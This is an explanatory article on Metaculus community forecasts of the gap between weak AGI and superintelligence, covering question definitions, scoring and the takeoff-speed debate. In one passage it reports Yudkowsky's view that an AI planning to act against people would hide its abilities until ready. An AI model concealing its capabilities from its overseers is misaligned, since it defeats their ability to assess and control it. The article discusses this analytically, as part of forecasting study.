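# Metaculus forecasts of the months from weak AGI to superintelligence

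## How Metaculus forecasts, and its 2020 definition of weak AGI

Since December 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus has asked its users how many months will pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The latest estimate, from sometime between mid-May and late July 2026, is 28.1 months.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do roughly the range of mental work a person can. "Weak" AGI is a narrower term for a single AI system that passes four tests a Metaculus user set down in January 2020. A superintelligent AI is one far beyond human ability. The time between the two is one measure of takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the gap is short, governments and developers will have little time to learn from the first weak AGI before a much more powerful system exists.

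What 28.1 months means depends on how Metaculus arrives at the number and on the event that starts the clock.

### How the site combines and scores forecasts

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus. Anyone can sign up and submit a forecast, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*. The site collects probabilities directly from its users, unlike a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares in an outcome and the price serves as the forecast. The 357 people behind the mid-2026 estimate are therefore volunteers who found the question interesting, not a sample of AI researchers or of any other group.

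They are, by default, people. Metaculus leaves bots out of its combined forecasts unless a reader chooses to include them. That choice matters more than it used to, since Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. (Nothing stops a human user from consulting one.)

On a question whose answer is a number, each user enters a probability distribution, a curve that spreads 100% of their belief over the possible answers. They can build this curve from up to five bell-shaped logistic curves, each with its own weight. For example, someone who thinks superintelligence will follow either within weeks or only after decades can enter a curve with two peaks. The gap question's scale runs from about a day to 600 months. Users can also place probability beyond either end, but can't specify how far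 beyond.

Metaculus then combines the individual forecasts into a community prediction, based on a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In a simplified example from the site's help pages, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60% on a yes-or-no question, so the community prediction is 70%. When Cedar joins at 20%, the prediction falls to the new median of 60%. An average would have fallen to 53%, because a single outlier affects it more. A forecast counts until its author changes or withdraws it, so an estimate from 2022 can still be included, with less weight than one from last week.

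The argument for trusting the result is that individual errors tend to cancel out. Metaculus notes that this works only if the whole group is not biased in the same way. Forecasters can also influence one another. Metaculus hides the community prediction only for a while after a question opens, to keep the first few forecasts from anchoring the rest. On a question that has been open for years, nearly everybody could see the crowd's answer before giving their own, so 357 forecasts are rather less informative than 357 independent ones.

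Metaculus' scoring is meant to keep forecasters honest. It is based on the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a numerical answer x, the score is ln f(x), where f(x) is the height of the forecaster's curve at x. Metaculus adds a thin uniform layer to every curve so that scores can't fall without limit. The rule is "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a fair die. A forecaster who gives the true chance of a six, about 17%, averages −0.45 per roll, compared with −0.54 for a forecast of 5% and −0.51 for a forecast of 30%.

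Metaculus derives two other scores from the log score. The baseline score compares a forecast with a flat distribution, and the peer score compares it with everyone else's forecasts. The peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and those of the others, multiplied by 100, so the peer scores on any question add up to zero.

The way these scores treat time causes a problem for the gap question. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole period from a question's opening to its scheduled close. If the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. Without the zeros, users could score better by exaggerating their early forecasts. For example, a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve early only as a yes, so a user could benefit from forecasting a near-certain yes at the start and lowering the forecast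 towards the end.

The Metaculus user casens (2021) opened the gap question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, on 30 December 2021, with a closing date of 1 January 2150 and a scheduled resolution in 2200. Metaculus averages each forecaster's peer score over the 128 years between opening and closing. If superintelligence arrives at the start of 2030 and the question resolves at once, only eight of those years carry a score, so a forecaster who kept up an excellent peer score of +40 throughout ends with +2.5. An equally good forecaster who joined at the start of 2026 gets +1.25. If the question resolves late, the reward is larger, but many of the forecasters will have died by then. Metaculus also has a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast standing at one chosen moment. For this question the moment was 31 December 2021, a day after opening, so everyone who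 joined later missed it.

The scoring rule is still proper, so forecasters have no reason to lie, but they have very little reason to think hard or to come back and update. People do forecast out of curiosity or pride, and some of the 357 have surely taken great care, but the scoring system does little to encourage it. The site's good record comes from questions where forecasters did get feedback. On questions that resolved in 2021, the community prediction had a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.108, where zero is perfect and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. That record is weak evidence of accuracy on a question that has never given its forecasters any feedback.

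### Reading a skewed distribution

People quote the median, but it doesn't show how widely this forecast is spread. In July 2025, when Metaculus counted 320 forecasters, the median was 29.9 months. The community put a quarter of the probability below the lower quartile, 8.15 months, and a quarter above the upper quartile, 120 months. The interquartile range between them holds the middle half. The community also put 1.2% below 0.033 months, which is one day, and 12.1% above 600 months.

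| Time from weak AGI to superintelligence | Probability, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Less than a day | 1.2% |
| A day to 8.15 months | 23.8% |
| 8.15 to 29.9 months | 25% |
| 29.9 to 120 months | 25% |
| 120 to 600 months (10 to 50 years) | 12.9% |
| More than 600 months | 12.1% |

The Metaculus community thought a gap of more than fifty years was about half as likely as a gap of less than eight months. The median, about two and a half years, doesn't show how widely the forecast is spread. It is the value that the true answer is equally likely to fall above or below, not the single most likely value.

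The distribution is lopsided in months, with the lower quartile 22 months below the median and the upper quartile 90 months above it. It is nearly symmetric in ratios, since the median is 3.7 times the lower quartile and the upper quartile is 4 times the median. The forecast can therefore be read as 30 months, give or take a factor of four, with half the probability outside that range.

Because the forecast is skewed, its average is much higher than its median. If every slice of the table is set to its shortest possible value, with the last 12.1% at exactly 600 months, the average is about 98 months, more than three times the median. The true average must be higher still, but nobody can compute it because Metaculus does not collect the shape of the curve beyond the end of the scale.

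The 1.2% at the other end makes sense if the first system to pass the four tests could itself be superintelligent, since the gap could then be under a day. The quartiles don't show why the community forecast is so wide. The 320 forecasters could each be very unsure, or they could be split into confident groups that disagree with one another.

### The four tests of question 3479

Metaculus counts the months from weak AGI, which it defines in an older question, number 3479. The user Anthony (2020), presumably the co-founder Aguirre, opened that question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on 18 January 2020. The fullest copy of its text is a repost, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). The background section begins with experts' disagreement. In one survey, half of the AI researchers gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence"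 by 2040, while a fifth thought even odds would not come until 2100 or later. Anthony hoped that forecasters could narrow the range.

The forecast needed an event that people could recognise. The definition requires a single unified software system that can do four things, which it describes as easy for a typical college-educated person. Anthony did not explain why each test was chosen, but the reasons are fairly clear from the tests' standing in the field at the time.

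The system must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges converse with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The Loebner Prize was an annual Turing test contest. Its silver medal was for a program that judges could not tell from a human in typed conversation, and no program ever won it. Because judges may raise any subject, the test checked the breadth of a system's abilities.

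The system must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande data set, or on a comparable set where humans reach 90%. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. Resolving the pronoun takes knowledge of trophies and suitcases, not just grammar. Winograd schemas were a standard test of common sense in 2020. The definition specifies a "robust" version because programs had found statistical giveaways in earlier collections of these sentences. Winogrande was designed to exclude them.

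The system must reach the 75th percentile on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that took a score of 600. The percentile is measured against students of the same year, three quarters of whom fall short of it, which is slightly at odds with the claim that the tasks are easy. The system gets only images of the exam pages, so it also has to read the text and diagrams. Its training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams, although other mathematics problems are allowed if they are arguably distinct. The limit was meant to separate mathematical reasoning from familiarity with the exam. It also means that a developer must know, and be willing to disclose, what was in the training data.

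Finally, the system must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms using the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. Learning programs that had mastered many other Atari games made almost no progress in this one, because a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. Programs that later did better needed far more play than any person would. The time limit makes the game a test of how quickly a system learns something new, and some forecasters regarded it as the requirement that kept the definition at all close to general intelligence.

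A single unified system must meet all four criteria. Otherwise, a developer could combine a chatbot, an exam solver and a game player and call the result general. The system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd sentence, or to report on its progress and name objects while it plays a game. Anthony added that this requirement was meant only to exclude a patchwork of specialised parts, not to test introspection.

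The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system, or when its developers state confidently and credibly that an existing system could do all this. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The question resolves to the date when the system and its capabilities were first publicly described, even if the judgement comes later. Weak AGI could therefore turn out to have arrived before anyone agreed that it had. People disagree about whether current systems already qualify.

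### How "AGI" became "weakly general"

Metaculus question 3479 is now about the first "weakly general" AI system, but an old web address for it still contains the words "first artificial general intelligence system". The wording of the definition changed similarly, from "an artificial general intelligence" to an "AI system", but the four tests stayed the same.

The title changed no later than January 2023, when the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, used the new one for its post *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023). It probably changed much earlier. The gap question, from December 2021, has "(weak) AGI" in its title, which would have made little sense without the distinction (unless that title has changed too).

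Metaculus most likely added "weakly" to distinguish the question from a second one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened on 23 August 2020 and has harder tests that include robotics. The second question's old address on Metaculus contains the same phrase about the first artificial general intelligence system, so the two questions seem to have once had the same title. If that is right, the change came after August 2020.

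The new word also addressed readers' complaints that the four tests fell well short of what most people mean by AGI, and that it was unclear how many forecasters had read past the title. The objection is reasonable, because the tests other than the Turing test are narrow tasks that a system could pass without being much good at anything else. Metaculus resolves questions only by their written criteria, so a forecaster who went by the old title was forecasting a different event. The gap question counts months from when a system meets the weaker standard, which doesn't require the ability to control a robot.

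## 2020–2021: two questions and two definitions of superintelligence

Metaculus has two questions about the time from weak AGI to superintelligence, and they define superintelligence differently. Matthew Barnett wrote the first in May 2020, about a "superintelligent oracle", and casens wrote the second in December 2021, about a "superintelligent AI". Both are tagged with the names of Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Paul Christiano, among others. These four have all written about what happens once AI reaches human level.

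### The dispute over takeoff speed

Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, debated takeoff speed on a blog in 2008. Hanson expected gradual change, like the Industrial Revolution. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, and he and Yudkowsky debated the question in posts and chats around the end of 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarised their exchange in April 2022.

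Yudkowsky thinks AI could become vastly superhuman within a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting. In his view, a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and one that has it can soon improve itself faster than anyone can respond. Christiano expects slightly weaker but already valuable systems to come first, so that the economy speeds up over several years and people can see what is coming. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

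Much of the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano was about chimpanzees. Neuron numbers roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little visible difference, while the second led to mathematics and nuclear bombs. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that steady growth in inputs can produce a sudden jump in ability. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, so large, easy gains could go unused for millions of years. He argued that AI companies want useful systems and will take any easy gain as soon as they find it. Yudkowsky conceded that progress should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for generality, and the analogy is weak evidence for either side.

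The harder disagreement is over AI that improves AI. Christiano says AI will be mediocre at this before it is great at it, so the acceleration will be gradual. Yudkowsky replies that "before" could mean a month before, and compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny change in how many new neutrons each neutron produces makes an enormous difference to the result. If each produces 0.999 on average, a single neutron leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out. If each produces 1.001, the expected number grows without limit.

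Astral Codex Ten objects that nothing in AI research corresponds to neutrons being lost, so any system that can keep improving itself is already past the threshold. How fast it improves then depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find, because the system is smarter, or harder, because the easy ones have already been found. For Yudkowsky to be right, the first effect must be much stronger than the second, and there must be no long period in which AI does much of the research but not all of it. The second condition seems doubtful, because interns already do much of the work in some human laboratories and still need the professor for the hardest problems.

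### Christiano's test of world output

Christiano expressed his view as a prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows 2.8% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth.

If output grows by 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth, Christiano's prediction is correct, because output more than doubled over the first four years. If growth in those four years is instead 3%, 3%, 10% and 30%, output rises by only 52% before the year of doubling, and his prediction is wrong. The test therefore counts some takeoffs as fast even though they give a year or two of very obvious warning.

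A Metaculus question based on this test stood at 69% in April 2022, close to the two-in-three chance Christiano gave a slow takeoff. It had fallen by about 4% after the debate. In a separate survey by Rafael Harth, on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer moved from 5 to 7. Yudkowsky apparently gained some support from the debate, although most forecasters still expected Christiano to be right.

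The 69% can't be converted into a number of months between weak AGI and superintelligence, because Christiano's test measures AI's effect on the economy, while the two questions about months concern what a single system can do. Useful systems that never learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge* could double output over four years, and superintelligence could still follow the first weak AGI within weeks. AI could also improve for years without much effect on output. Yudkowsky expects regulation to slow the use of AI so much that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car. He adds that a system planning to act against people would have a reason to hide its abilities until it was ready.

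### The oracle question and the gap question

| | Oracle question (4123) | Gap question (9062) |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Matthew Barnett | casens |
| Opened | 5 May 2020 | 30 December 2021 |
| Closes | 1 January 2200 | 1 January 2150 |
| Scheduled resolution | 1 January 2300 | 1 January 2200 |
| Scale | About a day to 360 months | About a day to 600 months |
| Clock starts | A weak AGI is created | A weak AGI is created |
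| Clock stops | First superintelligent oracle | First superintelligent AI is created |

The table takes the starting and stopping events from the question titles. The saved copies of both Metaculus pages include the forecasts and dates but not the resolution criteria, so they don't show exactly how superintelligence is defined or who decides that a system qualifies. This is a serious gap in the public record of a much-quoted forecast, because the number of months depends on what counts as superintelligence.

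In writing about AI, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. Going by its title, the oracle question is therefore about superhuman answers, while a "superintelligent AI" could also act in the world. That difference is probably why casens opened a second question when Barnett's already existed. The longer scale may have been another reason. A forecaster who expects a gap of 40 years can enter that on the gap question, but on the oracle question can only assign a probability to everything above 30 years as a single block.

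Both titles count from when a weak AGI is "created", but question 3479 resolves to the date when someone first describes the system publicly. If a company keeps its first weak AGI secret for six months and then announces it, the two readings differ by six months, which is a lot if the time from weak AGI to superintelligence is only a year or two.

Barnett's oracle question is three months older than the one on strong AGI, so the word "weak" in its title may have been added later, as it seems to have been in question 3479. If so, some of the earliest forecasters may have had a more capable system in mind.

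The tags offer only a hint about the missing definitions, because they show what a text mentions rather than what it requires. Metaculus tags the gap question with "Nobel Prize" and "RoboCup", a contest in which teams of robots play football. The text presumably mentions winning scientific prizes and beating people at football as things a superintelligent AI could do. If these are requirements, the gap question requires physical skill, but they could just as well be illustrations. Metaculus also gives the oracle question the tag "Robotics", although a system that only answers questions has no obvious need of a robot.

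### The tests for strong AGI

The criteria for question 5121, which opened between the other two, are easier to find, and Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* has a copy of them from February 2026. The question requires a single unified software system, as the weak AGI question does, and sets four tests that at least some humans can complete.

The system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio files. The test is "adversarial", which means the judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to try to expose the machine. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus' administrators think the test was well designed.

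The system must also be able to assemble a detailed model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 or an equivalent, from instructions written for people. Engineers may connect it to suitable robotic arms, but it must then work autonomously. This is the only one of the four tests that requires handling physical objects.

For knowledge, the system must average at least 90% across all the tasks in MMLU, a question-and-answer data set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. Because the threshold is an average, a system could do poorly in a few subjects and still pass. The last test is a set of programming problems scored by "top-1 strict accuracy", which means only the system's first answer to each problem counts and the program must pass every check.

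Passing these four tests doesn't require superintelligence. Few people, if any, could score 90% in all 57 subjects, but specialists can in their own fields, and many hobbyists can build the car. A system could pass all four tests and still be worse at science than a good scientist.

Some people doubt that a system would even need to be general to pass the strong AGI question's four tests. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small market on a rival forecasting site, stood at 76% for yes. Its author worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities on its own, might still qualify. The market resolves according to whether the author feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, so the 76% is mostly a forecast of one person's future opinion. The worry is reasonable, since four tests can only sample what a general system should be able to do.

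### A superhuman researcher that can't use its hands

A hypothetical AI best shows why the missing definitions matter. It does better research in every science than any human institution, but it can't control a robot even when engineers connect it to one. It also passes the four tests for weak AGI, none of which involves a robot.

This system is very probably a superintelligent oracle in the ordinary sense, since it can answer scientific questions better than anyone alive. But it is not a strong AGI, because it can't build the car. A superintelligent oracle could therefore arrive years before strong AGI, and a forecaster who expects that order isn't necessarily inconsistent.

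Whether the imaginary researcher would count as superintelligence for the gap question depends on the definition, and published definitions disagree about such a case. Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Superintelligent*, last updated in 2016, requires a system to be either better than all humans by a significant margin, or as good as it is possible to be, "across all cognitive domains". The second option covers games such as tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player can't beat a competent human. The definition doesn't require strength or dexterity. But guiding a robotic hand through a fiddly assembly is largely a matter of perception and planning, and if those count as cognitive, the imaginary researcher doesn't meet the definition.

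*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 report, defines superintelligence more strictly, as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Surgery and plumbing are human activities, so the researcher does not meet this definition either, unless "virtually all" excludes manual work. A system that fully met this definition would almost certainly have passed the strong AGI tests already.

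Suppose the first weak AGI appears in January 2028, the superhuman researcher in January 2029, and a system that is also superhuman at physical work in January 2033. The answer to the oracle question is then about 12 months. The answer to the gap question is also 12 months if its definition covers only intellectual work, but 60 months if it includes physical skill. Two forecasters who agree on all three dates could still enter very different numbers because they read or remembered the definition differently.

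The four-year gap between the last two dates may be too long. A superhuman researcher could work on robotics and might, within weeks, produce a system that can build the car. On Yudkowsky's view of takeoff, AI would cross the various thresholds close together, so the choice between them hardly matters. If progress is gradual, as Christiano expects, AI could cross them years apart, and the choice would matter a great deal.

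### Who should draw the line

Even a definition limited to intellectual work leaves open whether the system must surpass individuals or groups. An AI that is better than every individual scientist may still be worse than a university or a whole research field, and the time between those two levels could be a large part of the takeoff. *From AGI to ASI* uses the higher level partly to avoid separating individuals from groups. It also notes that current models are already superhuman in many respects, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks. A definition based on a few impressive achievements could therefore count a system as superintelligent too early.

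A mathematical definition would avoid arguments about which tasks to include. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one, which scores an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ with suitably bounded rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simple environments count for more. *From AGI to ASI* treats a system as superintelligent if it scores significantly higher than AGI. No program can compute K in general, so Metaculus could never use the exact score to settle a question.

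Manifold users can bet on whether the site will declare that superintelligence exists within six months of declaring that AGI does. Manifold uses monthly polls to determine when users believe that weak AGI has arrived. The polls don't define AGI, except that a weak system need not physically manipulate the world. When the market opened, a third of respondents thought weak AGI already existed, and the trend pointed to a consensus in February 2025. According to the market's description, other forecasts rely on "arbitrary resolution criteria chosen by a single person".

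That criticism applies to both Metaculus questions if, as is usual on the site, the person who wrote each question also wrote its criteria. But with polls, people can change what they mean by AGI from one month to the next, and traders may be able to vote on the outcome of their own bets. Written criteria at least stay the same when opinion changes, though this helps only if forecasters read them.

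## 2022–2024: a moving median and a charge of inconsistency

Metaculus graphs each question's past medians, but archived copies of its pages keep only the figures for the day they were saved. Tracking the gap question before 2025 therefore means relying on numbers that people happened to quote, sometimes without saying which question they meant.

### Which question were people quoting?

The earliest figure comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*. He argued that there is little point worrying about the population in 2100, because AI will probably have transformed the world by then. He reported that Metaculus forecasts put AGI in 2029 and superintelligence 41 months later. *Superintelligence*, an index of extracts from his blog, preserves the passage. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released a reading of the post on 5 August 2022, so the figure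 dates from then or shortly before.

Alexander's "AGI" was almost certainly weak AGI. At the end of October 2022, the median date was 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI, and only the first is close to 2029. The 41-month figure could have come from either the gap question or the oracle question. The gap question is more likely, because it stood at 42 months in late 2024, when the oracle question was at about 20 months.

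It is harder to tell when a figure of about 10 months was current and which question it came from. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum quoted it alongside a date of 2038 for strong AGI and an 11-year wait between weak and strong AGI, which puts weak AGI in 2027. Both dates fall between the medians of October 2022 and those of 24 March 2023, when Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, put weak AGI a little over two years away. The 10-month figure is therefore probably from the winter of 2022–23. But the reader described it only as the time to superintelligence after "the first AGI", which fits both the gap question and the oracle question. If it came from the gap question, that question's median fell by about three quarters in roughly half a year, but if it came from the oracle question, it is not evidence that the gap median changed.

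*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* gives the next figure, a median of 25.82 months. It quotes the gap question's full title, so the figure definitely belongs to that question. The post has no date, but it is probably from between March 2023 and November 2024, because its median for weak AGI, 14 April 2026, lies between the medians from those two months.

| When | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Weak AGI to superintelligence |
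|---|---|---|---|
| By 5 August 2022 | 2029 | | 41 months (probably the gap question) |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | |
| Probably winter 2022–23 | 2027 | 2038 | About 10 months (question unknown) |
| 24 March 2023 | Mid-2025 | About 2033 | |
| Probably 2023 or 2024 | April 2026 | January 2031 | 25.8 months (gap question) |
| November 2024 | October 2027 | | 42.2 months (gap question), 19.7 (oracle question) |

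In November 2024, the gap question on Metaculus had 283 forecasters and quartiles of 12.1 and 141.6 months. A month later, the oracle question had 231 forecasters and quartiles of 4.5 and 119 months. The lower numbers make sense if an oracle is easier to build.

The median gap thus probably fell from 41 months to 26, then rose to 42. That is a small movement for such an uncertain forecast, since 26 months is well inside the interquartile range of November 2024. A small number of forecasters could also have caused it. Because recent forecasts count for more, Metaculus users have a rule of thumb that about √n new forecasts can substantially change the median of a question with n forecasters, which is about 17 new forecasts for 283 forecasters.

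Forecasts on the date questions moved much further. In early 2020, the median date for weak AGI was 2050, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It later moved to October 2042, and about a year after that to January 2026.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* plotted the median forecasts for strong AGI over time and fitted a straight line. The median had moved 5.5 years earlier for each year that passed. Extending the line gave strong AGI on 9 October 2025, and a fit that used only the forecasts since 2022 gave 31 October 2023. Both dates passed, and in October 2025 the median was June 2033.

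There was little reason to extend the line, because a well-informed crowd's median shouldn't have a predictable trend. A forecaster who expects the median to keep falling should lower their own forecast at once. There was also no trend to extend if, as another commenter thought, the plot showed one steep drop in early 2022 and little change afterwards.

### Superintelligence before strong AGI?

The forum reader who quoted the 10-month figure found it confusing. If weak AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence 10 months later, superintelligence exists by 2028. But forecasts on the same site put strong AGI in 2038. Together, the forecasts implied ten years in which a superintelligent AI existed but no AI could pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car. Someone replied that Metaculus' answers were inconsistent, and that people had pointed this out at least twice before without effect.

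Leong's readers on LessWrong had the same argument in three comments. One reader linked to the gap question and wrote that the forecasts were not internally consistent. The reply was "Difference in criteria." The third comment was that the criteria still imply a gap at least as long as the difference between the two dates.

The reply works for the oracle question, because an oracle doesn't have to build anything. If the 10 months came from there, the reader had found no contradiction. For the gap question, it works only if a system can count as superintelligent without physical skill. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* offers a hint that it can't: its author checked the gap question and found "the same definition of strong AI" as in the strong AGI question. The remark is ambiguous, since the gap question asks about superintelligence, but it favours the rejoinder. (The post also quotes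 a stricter version of the strong AGI tests than Longterm Wiki's copy. A system needs at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as an average of 90%, so it can't do very badly in a few subjects and still pass.)

A more mundane explanation is that some forecasters overlooked the word "weak". Tom Davidson, a researcher who modelled takeoff speeds at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated that superintelligence would follow AGI within 1 to 12 months. A median of 10 months falls in that range. But Davidson's AGI can do about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which is much harder than passing an SAT paper and playing *Montezuma's Revenge*. Anyone who entered a similar number while thinking of a similar AGI was counting from a point years after weak AGI.

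The apparent conflict has shrunk over time. In the winter of 2022–23, the medians for weak and strong AGI were about 132 months apart, while the median forecast for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence was 10 months. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* gives AGI medians 57 months apart and a gap median of 26 months. In October 2025, the figures were 68 and 33 months. By the latest reading, from mid-2026, the strong AGI median had moved to November 2030, 38 months after the weak AGI median, and the gap median was 28 months.

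So the gap is still shorter than it should be on the rejoinder's reasoning. The reasoning has a mistake in it, though.

### Why medians don't subtract

Let W, S and A be the dates of weak AGI, strong AGI and superintelligence. If superintelligence can't come before strong AGI, then A − W is always at least S − W. The rejoinder is therefore right that the median of A − W must be at least the median of S − W. But Metaculus doesn't ask for S − W. The forum readers subtracted the median of W from the median of S, which can give a very different number from the median of S − W.

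The median time for a whole project can be much longer than the sum of the medians for its stages. Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 30 months, independently of the other. The median for each stage is 2 months, and the two medians add up to 4. The nine equally likely totals for the project are 2, 3, 3, 4, 31, 31, 32, 32 and 60 months, so its median is 31. It is that high because five of the nine totals include at least one 30-month stage.

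The forecasts for weak AGI and for the gap both have long upper tails like this. The median date of superintelligence should therefore be later than the median date of weak AGI plus the median gap. A commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* made the general point that even consistent forecasters could produce median dates whose difference doesn't equal the median gap. Nobody in the thread worked out whether the effect was big enough to matter.

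### Adding the whole forecasts

Metaculus provides enough data to estimate it for mid-2026. The median forecast for weak AGI is 3 September 2027, with quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. Counted from 1 July 2026, the median is 14.1 months away and the quartiles are 2.8 and 40 months away. The median forecast for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence is 28.1 months, with quartiles of 8.45 and 117 months.

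A lognormal curve is a reasonable shape for both delays. It is a distribution whose logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve, so it can't go below zero and has a long upper tail. It needs only a median and a width σ, which the quartiles supply:

σ = ln(upper quartile / lower quartile) / 1.349.

This gives σ = 1.98 for the delay until weak AGI and 1.95 for the gap. If the two delays are independent, the chance that superintelligence arrives within t months is

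P(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(w) G(t − w) dw,

where f(w) is the probability density of weak AGI arriving after w months and G(t − w) is the chance that the gap is no longer than the time left. The median is the t at which P(t) reaches one half.

The full calculation gives about 74 months, or September 2032, for the arrival of superintelligence. Simply adding the two medians gives 42 months, or January 2030. The strong AGI median is November 2030, so superintelligence arrives almost two years after strong AGI under the full calculation but ten months before it under simple addition.

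The lognormal does not fit the weak AGI forecast very well, since it puts the upper quartile at 54 months and the forecast puts it at 40. A curve with a different width on each side of the median can match all three quartiles, and it lowers the answer to 67 months, or February 2032. The extreme tails matter less. In July 2025 the community gave a 12.1% chance of a gap longer than 600 months, while a lognormal fitted to the quartiles gives about 7%. Moving a few per cent of the probability from 40 years to 60 hardly changes the median, because both are far above it.

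Both fits also assume that weak AGI had not already arrived by July 2026, which some forecasters would dispute.

The same method works for October 2025, when Metaculus gave quartiles of April 2026 and May 2031 for weak AGI. There are only medians for the winter of 2022–23, so the last column of the table uses the widths from 2026 and a weak AGI date of mid-2027.

| | Strong AGI median | Superintelligence, adding medians | Superintelligence, adding whole forecasts |
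|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | 2038 | 2028 | About 2031 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | Mid-2030 | Mid to late 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | January 2030 | February to September 2032 |

The early conflict remains even if the forecasts are very wide, because a median gap of 10 months puts superintelligence about seven years before strong AGI. The forum reader was right to be confused if the 10 months came from the gap question and if superintelligence requires passing the strong AGI tests. In October 2025 the two medians roughly coincide, so there is almost no conflict, and in mid-2026 there is none.

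All of this assumes that the time until weak AGI and the gap from there to superintelligence are independent, which is probably the weakest assumption. Someone who thinks AI progress is slow will tend to expect both a late weak AGI and a long gap. If the two delays were perfectly correlated, their medians would add, and superintelligence would be back at January 2030. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the delays, the 2026 forecasts put superintelligence in the first half of 2031, still after strong AGI. At a correlation of about 0.6 or 0.7, the conflict returns and superintelligence comes before strong AGI. The October 2025 forecasts are more sensitive to correlation, and 0.5 is enough to put superintelligence in early 2032, more than a year before strong AGI.

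The forecasts also have to be consistent at dates other than the medians. If superintelligence implies strong AGI, it can't be more likely than strong AGI by any given date. In mid-2026 the community gave strong AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 26 March 2028. The chance of superintelligence by the same day is about 20% if the delays are independent and about 28% if they have a correlation of 0.5. The 28% figure is slightly above the 25% limit, but a three-point discrepancy is well within the error of a curve fitted to three numbers.

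### Three questions, three crowds

Even a clear contradiction wouldn't show that any single forecaster was confused. About 1,800 people have forecast weak AGI and 1,900 strong AGI, but only 357 have answered the gap question, so at least four in five of the weak AGI forecasters haven't answered it. Those who have are presumably more interested in superintelligence than the rest, and may well expect it sooner. Another commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* noted that some forecasts are also old because people forget to update them.

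Someone in that thread also suggested that the site's "traders" had left an arbitrage opportunity unexploited. Traders on a prediction market could profit from contradictory prices until the contradiction disappeared, but a Metaculus user who spots a conflict can only enter one more forecast on each question. An inconsistency can therefore last for years after forum users know about it.

One forum reader was harsher, arguing that nobody has shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods and that Metaculus' AI dates are noise. Commenting on Leong's post in March 2023, Vasco Grilo reported that the community prediction a year before resolution had an average Brier score of 0.145 across 334 Metaculus questions of all kinds. On the 13 questions about AI, it was 0.254, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Thirteen questions are too few to prove much, and they were yes-or-no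 questions, not forecasts of dates or durations. Still, the score is poor for forecasts only one year ahead.

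## 2025–2026: an estimate near 30 months and a disputed starting point

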